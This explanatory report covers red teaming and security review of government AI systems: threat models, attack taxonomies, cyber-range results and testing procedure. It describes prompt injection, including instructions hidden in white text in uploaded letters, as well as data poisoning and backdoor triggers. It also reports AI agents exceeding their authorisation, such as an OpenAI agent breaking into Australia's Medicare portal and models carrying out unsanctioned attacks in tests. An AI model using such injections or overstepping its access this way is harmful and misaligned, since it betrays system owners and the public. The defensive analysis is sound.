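# Red teaming and security review of AI systems in government: requirements, testers, threat models and capacity

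## What AI red teaming and security review are

AI red teaming is structured testing in which people or programs act as an adversary and try to make an AI system fail, so that its owners can fix the failures or decide whether to accept them. A security review is a wider examination of the system's design, suppliers, data flows, access rights and test results that ends in a decision on whether a government body may use the system. Both practices grew out of computer security. Governments now apply them to AI systems, but their skill and funding vary widely.

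Red teaming and security review usually take place when an agency wants to offer the public an AI assistant. The UK's Government Digital Service, which runs the GOV.UK website, built the first prototype of its assistant, GOV.UK Chat, in July 2023. The assistant uses published official guidance to answer questions about topics such as tax, benefits and visas. More than 10,000 people tried it in two public pilots. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), answer accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest measurement to 90%, and the system's guardrails stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts, which are inputs meant to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

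Those 508 attempts were whatever members of the public happened to try. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes red-team exercises that the team ran with two other government bodies, the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), to test the assistant against more determined attackers. UK AISI tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In a written answer of March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said that Anthropic, whose models power the assistant, helped with the guardrails and the red teaming. The assistant went live in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026 without publicity, so that the team could watch real use first. The Government Digital Service announced it on 14 May in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). The team's engineers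 wrote that no application of this kind is "completely foolproof", so whoever approved the release accepted a risk that the tests had only roughly measured.

New York City's experience was worse, and no attacker was involved. In October 2023 the city launched a chatbot for small business owners, and it later advised companies to break the law. A review that covered only whether hackers could break in might well have passed it. Mayor Eric Adams conceded that some answers were wrong but kept the tool online, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). The New York City Comptroller (2025) later audited the wider programme, found weak oversight and testing, and judged the chatbot unreliable. The city's technology office rejected every recommendation. The city had taken the chatbot down by 4 February 2026, according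 to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

### Six activities and the questions they answer

Officials and suppliers often use the names of these activities loosely, although each activity answers a different question.

| Activity | What happens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI red teaming | People or programs play an adversary against the AI system | How could someone make this system fail, and how badly? |
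| Penetration test | Authorised testers mimic real attacks on an application or network | Can an intruder get past the security features? |
| Benchmark | Testers run a fixed set of questions or tasks and score the results | How well does this model do on this set, next to other models? |
| Capability evaluation | Testers measure what a model is able to do, often at dangerous tasks | What could this model do for someone who meant harm? |
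| Security review | Officials examine the design, suppliers, data, access and test results | May we use this system, and on what conditions? |
| Audit | An examiner from outside the project checks conduct and results against rules or promises | Did the responsible body do what it should have done? |

Older security vocabulary already distinguished penetration testing from red teaming. A 2019 glossary from the University at Albany limits penetration testing to the security features of an application, system or network, but defines red teaming as any simulation of an adversary's decisions or behaviour that helps the defence. The distinction is less clear for generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request. In October 2024, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) observed that people in this field associate red teaming more closely with penetration testing. GAO also noted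 that the field lacks standards for running benchmarks, and that test questions can leak into a model's training data, after which a good score may reflect memorisation.

Capability evaluation and red teaming are easy to confuse because the same specialists often do both. A capability evaluation might test whether a model can write working attack code, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. Red teaming tests whether an outsider can get that code with the safeguards on. An agency running a benefits assistant cares mostly about the red teaming result, while a national institute worried about cyberattacks needs both.

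The security review covers all these results, along with matters that testing the model cannot reveal, such as where the data goes and who holds the passwords. The review is based on a threat model, a written statement of who might attack or misuse the system, what they want, what access they have and what harm could follow. In the US federal government, the review leads to an authorization to operate, which is a responsible official's formal decision to accept the risk of running an information system.

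### History of the term

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s, the National Security Agency applied the idea to computing, using red teams to probe the security of classified systems. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Defense Department set up red-team units of a different kind, to challenge its own assumptions.

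The AI field adopted the computing sense of *red team*. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes a red team as a group authorised to emulate an adversary's attack on an organisation, to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work.

The meaning of AI red teaming widened in 2023. Axios' *Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety* (2023) noted that the term had come to include any programme that lets users look for prompts that produce bad outputs. President Biden's executive order 14110 of 30 October 2023, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), made this wider meaning official. It defined AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often carried out under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. The flaws could include discriminatory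 outputs and undesirable behaviour. Dedicated teams using adversarial methods would do the work "most often", so the definition did not require an adversarial approach.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI hacking in the White House's executive order* objected that this made red teaming an umbrella term for many kinds of test, and warned against conflating it with penetration tests, bug bounties (rewards for outsiders who report flaws) and automated scanning. The order's breadth has some merit, since New York's chatbot caused harm without an attacker. But it also means that a supplier could run almost any structured test and truthfully tell a buyer that it had red-teamed its product.

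President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), but people still use "red teaming" loosely. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of practitioners, some testers at outsourcing firms described red teaming as adversarial simulation aimed at technical risks, while others likened the work to content moderation. An agency that sees "red teamed" in a sales document therefore still has to ask who attacked what, and how.

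### Why ordinary software testing falls short

Conventional testing compares what a program does with what its specification requires. In the simple case, the same input always gives the same output, and a program that passes a test will keep passing it until somebody changes the code. Some AI still works this way. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) classes systems that follow rules written by people as "just software" that presents nothing new for testers. A machine learning model instead derives its own procedure from examples and may store it in billions of numbers that have no plain interpretation. According to the guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many such components, because their outputs are unpredictable in practice, small changes in input can have large effects, and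 testers struggle to generalise from the cases they tried.

Because an AI system's outputs can vary for the same prompt, testers need to try each prompt many times. If a prompt defeats the safeguards once in a hundred tries, a tester who tries it once has a 99% chance of missing the problem. Assuming the tries are independent, the tester needs about 300 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and an attacker on a public website can make that many in an afternoon.

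Attackers can also manipulate an AI system through the text it reads. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in that text, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. A job applicant, for example, might put invisible text in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. The attack resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Web developers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the user's text separate from the program's commands. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains why this defence does not work for language models. A model only predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, and has no internal boundary between instructions and data.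 Filters for known phrases do little, since an attacker can reword a request endlessly. He concludes that developers may never fully eliminate the weakness, and that an organisation unable to tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the job.

AI systems can also change after they are tested. GOV.UK Chat's designers built it so that they could swap in newer models, and after a swap, earlier test results describe a different system. The US government's assistant, America.gov, opened on 29 September 2026 and at first contradicted President Trump's claims about the 2020 election. By 1 October it had stopped addressing some political questions, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Whatever the cause, a tester's record of its answers on the first day was out of date by the third. MITRE's *AI Red Teaming*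 (2024), a memo from a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, concludes that testing has to recur, and that it makes a system "safer" in the areas examined but not generically "safe".

### The layers of an AI system

GOV.UK Chat passes each question through several pieces of software before answering. One guardrail screens the question. A router, itself a language model, separates greetings and requests for advice from questions that official guidance can answer. A search component finds relevant passages from GOV.UK, using an Amazon model that matches text by meaning. Anthropic's Claude model writes a reply from those passages, and a second guardrail checks it. The whole system runs on Amazon's cloud. Testers can attack any of these parts, but different organisations control access to them.

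| Layer | In GOV.UK Chat | Who controls it | What a tester might try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic's Claude | The developer, the organisation that trains the model | Jailbreaks that work on the model wherever it runs |
| Application around the model | Search, router, instructions to the model, guardrails | The deploying agency (the body that puts the system to use) or its contractor | Getting a harmful question past the first guardrail |
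| Agent with tools | None at launch | The agency, which grants the permissions, and the owners of any connected systems | Hiding an instruction in a document so that the system acts on it |
| Hosting infrastructure | Amazon Web Services | The cloud provider, with the agency responsible for its own settings | Using a stolen password or a badly set access right |

Control matters because it determines who can repair a fault. An agency that finds a jailbreak in a commercial model cannot retrain the model, but it can report the flaw to the developer, tighten its own guardrails or, often most dependably, limit what the system can reach. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components by putting the right controls around them, and that secure components can combine into a vulnerable system. A developer's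 clean test report on a model therefore does little to show whether the assistant an agency builds on it is secure. Majumdar and colleagues think current practice focuses too much on models, and they likewise want red teams to examine the whole system.

Attacks can do the most harm at the agent layer. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as sending messages or changing records, as well as producing text. A successful prompt injection against an assistant that only answers questions produces a bad answer, but David C warns that against an agent it can be as bad as giving the attacker the tools directly. He recommends that when a model reads text from an outside party, designers reduce its privileges to that party's. Governments are moving towards agents. America.gov gave only information at launch but is planned to handle forms, applications and renewals from 2027,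 according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). The Government Digital Service is also experimenting with agents. A security review of the question-answering version would not cover either change.

### One branch of software testing, or a field of its own?

CISA, the US agency that defends civilian federal networks and helps state and local bodies, has argued that AI red teaming does not call for a separate discipline. In *AI Red Teaming*, a post written for the agency, Spring and Bawa define it as third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems. They treat it as part of AI testing, which they consider part of the software testing that engineers have practised for more than four decades.

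Spring and Bawa dispute three supposed differences between AI and other software. The first is that AI endangers safety as well as security. Other software did so long ago. In 1986, flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The cause was a race condition, in which operations run in the wrong order. Such faults appear unpredictably and are hard to reproduce. The second supposed difference is that AI must be checked for reliability in unfamiliar conditions, but designers of automatic brakes already test for slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. The third is that AI is unpredictable, to which Spring and Bawa reply that all software is unpredictable to some degree. They cite Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no general method can establish the interesting properties of every possible program. They also cite a 2021 flaw in the web server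 NGINX, where a tiny change in network input could give an attacker control of the machine. They accept that the tools for AI differ, but argue that organisations waste time and money if they set up a parallel testing process for it.

Those who disagree argue that AI is fundamentally different from software. According to Sinha and colleagues, they want separate centres for disclosing AI flaws and separate bug bounties, and they fear that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. Sinha and colleagues mostly side with CISA, because attackers take the easiest route whether or not it runs through the AI. They cite a research review in which none of the 69 papers on cyber red teams described an attack on an AI component, and none of the 99 papers on AI red teams reported scanning for or exploiting conventional flaws.

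CISA's case is strong on organisation and weaker on method. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure for all programs, but engineers can still prove things about a particular program, and they can usually repair a conventional flaw with a small change to the code. By contrast, Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. They advise security teams to report such weaknesses as lasting classes of vulnerability and build defences around them. Both positions support much the same arrangement for an agency, which can keep its existing security process, with its rules of engagement and accountable official, and bring in people who know how language models fail.

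### The government bodies involved

Some government bodies can find those people more easily than others. Defence and intelligence organisations have red-teamed their own systems for decades and employ dedicated test teams. National AI institutes concentrate on frontier models. They include UK AISI and CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025 and then CAISI until autumn 2026. Large civilian departments have security staff and long experience of authorising conventional systems. Small agencies may want the same AI products but have few or no specialists to examine them. Local governments range from New York, which built its own chatbot, to towns that buy whatever their software supplier offers.

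Some government bodies exist partly to help others. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods and services, including AI, for the US federal government. CISA offers security assessments to federal and non-federal bodies. Spring and Bawa wrote that CISA had already begun to receive requests for penetration tests of large language models and expected more.

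## The threats a review tests against

An agency that asks CISA or a contractor to attack its language model has to specify in its threat model which attacker the testers should imitate. A dishonest applicant and a foreign intelligence service would use different methods, and few teams have time to imitate both. If the system withstands testers imitating the applicant, it may still be vulnerable to the intelligence service.

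### How to build a threat model

A working threat model specifies six things for each threat: the adversary, the goal, the access, the knowledge, the resources and the harm. Suppose a benefits office has an assistant that summarises claimants' letters. The adversary is a claimant who wants the office to cancel a debt. His access is the letter he sends. He knows from the office's privacy notice that software will read it, but not which model the office uses or what instructions it follows. His resources are one evening and a free chatbot. The harm is the loss of a few hundred pounds to the office, or much more if he posts his method online.

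An entry such as "hackers might misuse the assistant" is too vague to test. From the claimant's entry, a tester knows to hide instructions in letters and check whether the summaries change, and she knows that stealing a password is outside the exercise.

The most detailed public vocabulary for access and knowledge comes from NIST. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify each attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life, the attacker's goal, the attacker's capabilities and access, and what the attacker knows. For generative AI they distinguish four kinds of access:

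- Query access: the attacker can send the system inputs.
- Resource control: the attacker can change documents or web pages that the system will read.
- Training data control: the attacker can change some of what the model learns from.
- Model control: the attacker can alter the model itself.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from "black-box", where they see only the system's outputs, to "white-box", where they have the whole model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. An agency that builds on one of these open-weight models should assume that attackers can test attacks on an identical copy for as long as they like.

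The NIST headings do not cover the attacker's time and money or the harm to the public, so an agency has to supply these from its own knowledge of its work. Vassilev and colleagues say risk depends partly on how severe the outcome would be, but they do not recommend an acceptable level of risk because it varies so much with context.

### The model as a weapon

In one type of threat, someone uses a model to hurt other people. The model does what its user wants, and the victims may never have used it. The main worries are help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. The typical adversary is a person or small group with bad intentions and too little expertise, who uses an ordinary account or a downloaded model. Testers try to find out how much more the model would help such an adversary than a search engine and textbooks would.

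Some developers express these threats as thresholds. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Before releasing its Astra model in 2026, the company said early test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level. The definition describes capability in detail but does not specify an adversary, which is reasonable for a developer with many varied users but would be of little use to a benefits office.

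GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign in February 2026. He reportedly used passwords stolen in earlier incidents to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. In June 2026, investigators found attackers using a group of AI agents to read security research for new techniques, test malicious code against different security products and report which versions escaped detection. Experts told GAO that there are no widely accepted criteria for assessing how good generative AI is at attack or defence, so two testers can reasonably disagree about the same model.

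### The government's system as the target

Most agencies have more reason to fear attacks on their own systems. Prompt injection is the best-known example. Vassilev and colleagues call it indirect when the instructions arrive in a document, as opposed to direct prompting, where the attacker is the person using the system. Government offices are especially exposed to indirect injection because they invite the public to send them documents. Their taxonomy lists indirect injection under three attacker goals, because it can stop a system from working, distort its answers or leak private information.

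Data poisoning corrupts a model's training data. Developers collect much of this data from the public web, where attackers can tamper with it. Few agencies train a model from scratch, but some train an existing model further on their own records, and many connect one to a searchable collection of documents. A false document in that collection can mislead the model even if the model was never trained on it.

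In data extraction, the attacker gets a system to reveal its training data, its private instructions or the contents of connected files. A related attack, membership inference, reveals only whether a particular record was in the training data, but that can still be damaging. For example, if an agency trained a model on the files of people suspected of fraud, the attack could reveal that a particular person was a suspect.

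Model theft usually means reconstructing a model by sending it many queries and studying the answers. The copy is inexact but may perform about as well as the original. Vassilev and colleagues point out that model theft is often a step towards another attack. A fraudster with a rough copy of a tax authority's risk-scoring model could privately adjust a false return until the copy scored it as low-risk, and then file it.

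Supply-chain compromise reaches the agency through something it bought or downloaded. A poisoned model can behave normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose, so ordinary acceptance testing is a poor defence. Developers also build many products on a few general-purpose models, so one flaw can appear in dozens of government systems.

The last threat in this family is abuse of an agent's permissions. An attacker who cannot log in to a records system may be able to manipulate an agent that is already logged in, and the agent's actions look like authorised work in the access log.

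### Failures without an attacker

Vassilev and colleagues leave out failures that occur without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. That is reasonable for a study of attacks, but an agency that copied its threat model from their taxonomy would have no entry for the bad advice that New York's chatbot gave. The agency can still use the same six items if it replaces the adversary with a circumstance, such as a landlord asking which tenants he may refuse.

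Biased treatment is harder to see. A system that ranks job applications might mark down people who trained abroad, for example. Each low score could look defensible by itself, and the harm becomes visible only when someone compares many scores across groups. The threat model therefore has to name those groups in advance.

Agents may also go beyond their instructions. In June 2026, researchers at OpenAI had an agent search the internet for information about public spending on medicines. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent tried different techniques to get the information and gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, which holds non-sensitive information about the country's public health insurance. It opened both public and non-public files. By late September, investigators had found no evidence that it had reached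 personal information. *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) called it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI's models may also have compromised three other government systems, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

It took a long time for anyone to notice. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian and TechCrunch, gives this sequence:

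| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets in through the portal's public reporting interface, without an account or password |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing its agents' earlier behaviour |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | Staff, who check that inbox once a day, read the email |
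| 15 September | Services Australia tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity authority |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the access, which it said happened during internal training and evaluation, and for how it responded afterwards. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese ordered an urgent review and said the findings would inform planned legislation on AI standards.

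From OpenAI's perspective this was a failure without an attacker, but Services Australia faced an intrusion much like any other, in which a stranger made a government server run commands. Reviewers who started the portal's threat model from motives could easily have missed it, because hardly anyone has a reason to steal health statistics that are mostly public. They would have caught it by starting from access, since anyone on the internet could reach the reporting interface. Agencies now have good reason to start from access and to give AI companies a monitored address for incident reports.

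Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. UK AISI has published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by an agent in one of its own routine cyber tests. AISI also found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A red team that uses AI agents to attack a government system therefore needs to include those agents in the threat model.

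### How the standard lists divide the ground

Agencies can usually choose the threats to test against from published sources. Besides the NIST taxonomy, these include MITRE ATLAS and two lists from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security.

ATLAS is a public knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of how intruders behave in computer networks. ATLAS groups techniques by the intrusion tactic they serve, from reconnaissance, through gaining access, to causing damage, and it includes case studies of real attacks and research demonstrations. A red team can use it to plan a whole attack, including the conventional steps before and after the AI is involved.

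OWASP's list for applications built on language models has ten risks, with prompt injection first. It also includes misinformation and "excessive agency" (a system having more permissions or independence than it needs), neither of which requires an attacker. In December 2025 OWASP (2025) released a separate top ten for agents, with contributions from hundreds of experts. The first entry is agent goal hijack, in which hidden instructions redirect an agent. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* also lists memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and the exploitation of people's trust in agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* rightly praises the list for being based on real incidents, but such a list will be slow to include attacks that nobody has yet caught.

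| Source | How it arranges threats | Failures without an attacker | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | By the attacker's goal, then by the access the attack needs | Left out | Filling in goal, access and knowledge |
| MITRE ATLAS | By the tactics of an intrusion | Left out | Planning a red-team exercise |
| OWASP list for language models | Ten risks to applications | Some included | Checking an assistant's design |
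| OWASP list for agents | Ten risks to agents | Some included | Deciding what an agent may do |

The four often describe the same event in different words. If a document with hidden instructions makes an assistant leak a file, the NIST taxonomy classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection with a privacy goal, which requires resource control. In ATLAS, it is one technique in a sequence that ends with the attacker stealing data. The OWASP lists classify it as prompt injection for a simple assistant and goal hijack for an agent. A supplier that reports against one list may therefore have covered more or less of another than the labels suggest.

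The Medicare breach is harder to classify. The NIST taxonomy doesn't cover it because there was no attacker. ATLAS could describe how the agent got in, but it attributes such steps to an adversary. The closest match is the "rogue agents" entry in OWASP's newer list.

An agency does not need all four. For an assistant that reads documents and writes text, the OWASP list for language models is the easiest place to start, and the NIST headings help turn each risk into something a tester can try. Since June 2025, NIST's website has carried a notice of an error on one of the index pages in Vassilev and colleagues' report, so anyone copying attack codes from that index should check the notice first.

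### What cheap automated attackers change

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them work at greater scale. A threat model can mostly keep its assumptions about attackers' goals, but its assumptions about their resources need revising. Small public bodies, for example, have long assumed, often without writing it down, that no skilled team would spend weeks attacking them.

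UK AISI has measured how quickly that assumption is weakening. It builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network. It finished all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts.

By December UK AISI had a much harder test, the Zero Energy range, which imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that UK AISI built the range with the US security company SpecterOps, and that NCSC helped to review its architecture. The range has separate zones for corporate, management and research work, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated protection on its computers. A model starts with a network connection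 but no password for the company's systems, and has to take control of the research zone without a deliberately planted route to find.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in every completed run | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. Both Astra models cost between $10 and $11 an hour. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median price per attempt, $10,000 would pay for 59 attempts.

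An agency needs to discount these results somewhat before using them in a threat model. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released versions. Zorz adds that no defenders, human or AI, responded to the intrusion, that one important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and that a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. However, UK AISI thinks that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

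The lack of defenders is a weaker reason to discount the result for a small agency than for a defence ministry, because a small agency may also have nobody watching its network at night. The network's design is a stronger reason. Zero Energy ran entirely on the company's own premises, with no cloud services, whereas many small offices now keep most of their files in the cloud.

Safeguards on leading commercial models may not keep attacks expensive for long, because open-weight models are cheap and users can remove their safeguards. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that in UK AISI's tests, a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A cheap run can still fail, but GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.5 on the cyber range The Last Ones, where open models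 trailed the leaders by roughly seven months. UK AISI cautions against using this gap to predict whether open models will match more recent jumps in ability.

Real attacks have started to follow. On 22 September, Martin wrote that software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate but attacks had not risen to match. Two months later, NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. They combined automated hacking software, some of it written for red teams, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

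RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model used progress a different model had made against the same target, which saved it time and money. An agency that has only partly cleaned up after an incident should assume that the next attacker will build on the previous attacker's progress.

An agency should stop ruling out a threat on the ground that the attack would take a skilled team several weeks. It can still rule one out if the attacker has no access or the system holds nothing that could cause harm.

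### Why national testers and agencies look at different threats

UK AISI describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It has studied more than 30 frontier systems in fields including cyber, chemistry and biology. Most of that work examines how a model could be used as a weapon, which is a reasonable focus for a national body.

If a model can help someone make a pathogen, the whole country is at risk, and no licensing office or tax authority is responsible for that risk. An agency cannot reduce it by declining to buy the model, since an attacker can still use it. Testing requires weapons specialists and often a version of the model without its safeguards, which a developer is more likely to share with a national institute than with a town council. One set of results is also useful to every government exposed to risks from the same model.

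The results of testing one government system apply less well to others, because they depend on which files that system can open and what it may do with them. Someone has to examine each system as its owner has set it up, and a national institute with a few hundred staff could not do that for every public body in the country.

The division is not complete, since UK AISI helped to red-team GOV.UK Chat, and staff from both the British institute and its American counterpart helped write the NIST taxonomy. Still, an agency that learns that a national institute has tested its supplier's model should ask what the institute tested for. A finding that the model gives little help with chemical weapons does not show whether a dishonest applicant can manipulate it.

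### A threat table for a small licensing agency

A hypothetical agency with 40 staff licenses electricians. Applicants upload certificates through its website and send questions by email. A contractor has built the agency an assistant on a commercial model in the cloud. The assistant can search every case file, including the uploads, and drafts replies. A caseworker reads each draft before sending it. The public cannot use the assistant directly.

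| Threat | Adversary and goal | Access | Knowledge and resources | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in an application | An unqualified applicant who wants a licence | Uploads a document | Guesses that AI reads the files; has a free chatbot and can reapply | A draft recommends approval, and an unsafe electrician works in people's homes |
| Leak of another person's file | Someone trying to find a former partner | Sends an email and waits for the reply | Knows the partner's name and trade | The reply reveals a home address |
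| False document in the files | A training company that wants customers | Uploads papers containing an invented rule | Knows the licensing rules well; needs little money | The assistant tells later applicants to buy a course they do not need |
| Stolen staff password | A criminal group that wants identity documents | Logs in as a caseworker | Has cheap AI agents that can work for days | The group copies thousands of files, and the assistant helps it find the best ones |
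| Curious or corrupt employee | A caseworker who looks up neighbours or sells records | Has a valid login | Knows the files and the office's habits | Private information leaks from cases the employee had no reason to open |
| Compromised supplier | A capable group that wants access to many customers | Tampers with a software update | Has high skill and spreads its costs over many victims | Files leave the agency without anyone there making a mistake |
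| False advice | None; an applicant asks an ordinary question | Sends an email | None needed | The applicant misses a deadline or works without a valid licence |
| Biased treatment | None; people with foreign certificates apply | Use the normal process | None needed | Drafts ask them for more evidence than they ask of others |
| Exceeding instructions | None; the assistant looks for a missing record | Uses whatever its account can reach | Has the model's own abilities | It opens a system that it had no permission to use |

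The table omits help with weapons because the assistant serves only the agency's own staff, and anyone who wanted such help could use a commercial chatbot. The table also omits model theft because the model belongs to the developer, which has far more to lose and far more people to protect it.

The agency cannot give all nine threats in the table equal attention. False advice is probably the most frequent, because it can happen without an attacker. Hidden instructions and file leaks come next, since any member of the public can attempt them with almost no effort. A stolen password would do the most damage of the threats the agency can control itself. A compromised supplier could do as much damage, but the agency will have to deal with that threat mainly through its contract.

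The caseworker who reads each draft is a better safeguard against some of these threats than others. She will probably notice a stranger's address in a letter. She is less likely to notice an invented rule in fluent official prose, particularly late in the day after forty good drafts. OWASP includes this kind of misplaced trust in its list for agents.

Writing the table can also lead to changes in the system before anyone tests it. The assistant can leak another person's file only because it can search every case when it answers one applicant. If the contractor limits each search to the file of the person who wrote in and the published rules, a hidden instruction cannot make the assistant reveal anyone else's file. If the agency keeps the wide search and later lets the assistant send replies by itself, the former partner's email becomes one of the most dangerous threats in the table.

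## How a red-team exercise and a security review are carried out

The licensing agency now knows which threats matter to it. To find out whether its assistant can withstand them, it needs people to attempt the attacks and an official who will act on the results. One of the most detailed public procedures for this work is the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), which has 15 steps: five to prepare, five to attack, and five to report and improve. It is mainly for companies that develop or provide systems built on language models, though buyers can use it too. The institute published the first edition in September 2024 and revised it in March 2025, after red-teaming an assistant that searches documents before it answers. The March 2025 edition is still the latest, though the institute has promised further revisions.

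An agency can think of the work as eight steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the scope | Threat model, system diagram, date of the decision | Questions that the exercise has to answer |
| Choose the access | List of components and who supplies each | What testers may see and touch in each component |
| Set the rules | Scope, suppliers' terms, the law | Signed permission, contacts, conditions for stopping |
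| Isolate the test | Copy of the system, invented records | A place where a successful attack harms nobody |
| Attack | Attack scenarios, tools, skilled people | A log of every input and output |
| Grade | The log, a written definition of success | Confirmed successes for each kind of attack |
| Rank | Confirmed successes, knowledge of the agency's work | Findings in order of severity |
| Fix, retest and decide | Ranked findings, time, money | A changed system, new results, a signed decision |

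### Fixing the scope

An exercise should inform a decision that someone has to make by a certain date. At the licensing agency, the director must decide whether to deploy the assistant in March with access to every case file. Testers can answer specific questions that her decision depends on, such as whether an uploaded certificate can change a recommendation or whether an email can make the assistant reveal another person's address, but they cannot answer the general question of whether the assistant is secure.

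The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends choosing the attacks in a meeting of the testers, the system's managers, security and risk staff, and experts in the work the system is used for. The testers explain which attacks are possible, the technical staff estimate how far each would reach, and the managers estimate the damage. The group picks the attacks that are most likely to work or would do the most harm. The testers then write a scenario for each attack, specifying its starting point, route and techniques. To test for the address leak, a tester might send an email from an outside account and attach a letter containing an instruction in white text.

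On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks that focuses on AI agents. An agency that plans to test an agent can take ideas from it, but the categories may change because NIST is taking comments until 18 December.

Agencies often set the scope too late. Majumdar and colleagues propose starting red teaming before anyone designs the system, by asking whether the job needs AI at all and what the system must never be able to do. At the licensing agency, asking the second question might have prevented the search across all case files, which is now hard to undo. The schedule also has to leave time for repairs, because the director has no real decision left to make if testing ends on a Friday and the system launches the following Monday.

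### Choosing the level of access

Testers can work with as little as an ordinary user has or as much as the model's own developer has.

| Access | What the testers have | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What any outsider has | Whether an outsider could succeed in the time available |
| Internal documents | Diagrams, source code, filter settings, the instructions given to the model | Whether someone who understands the defences could get round them |
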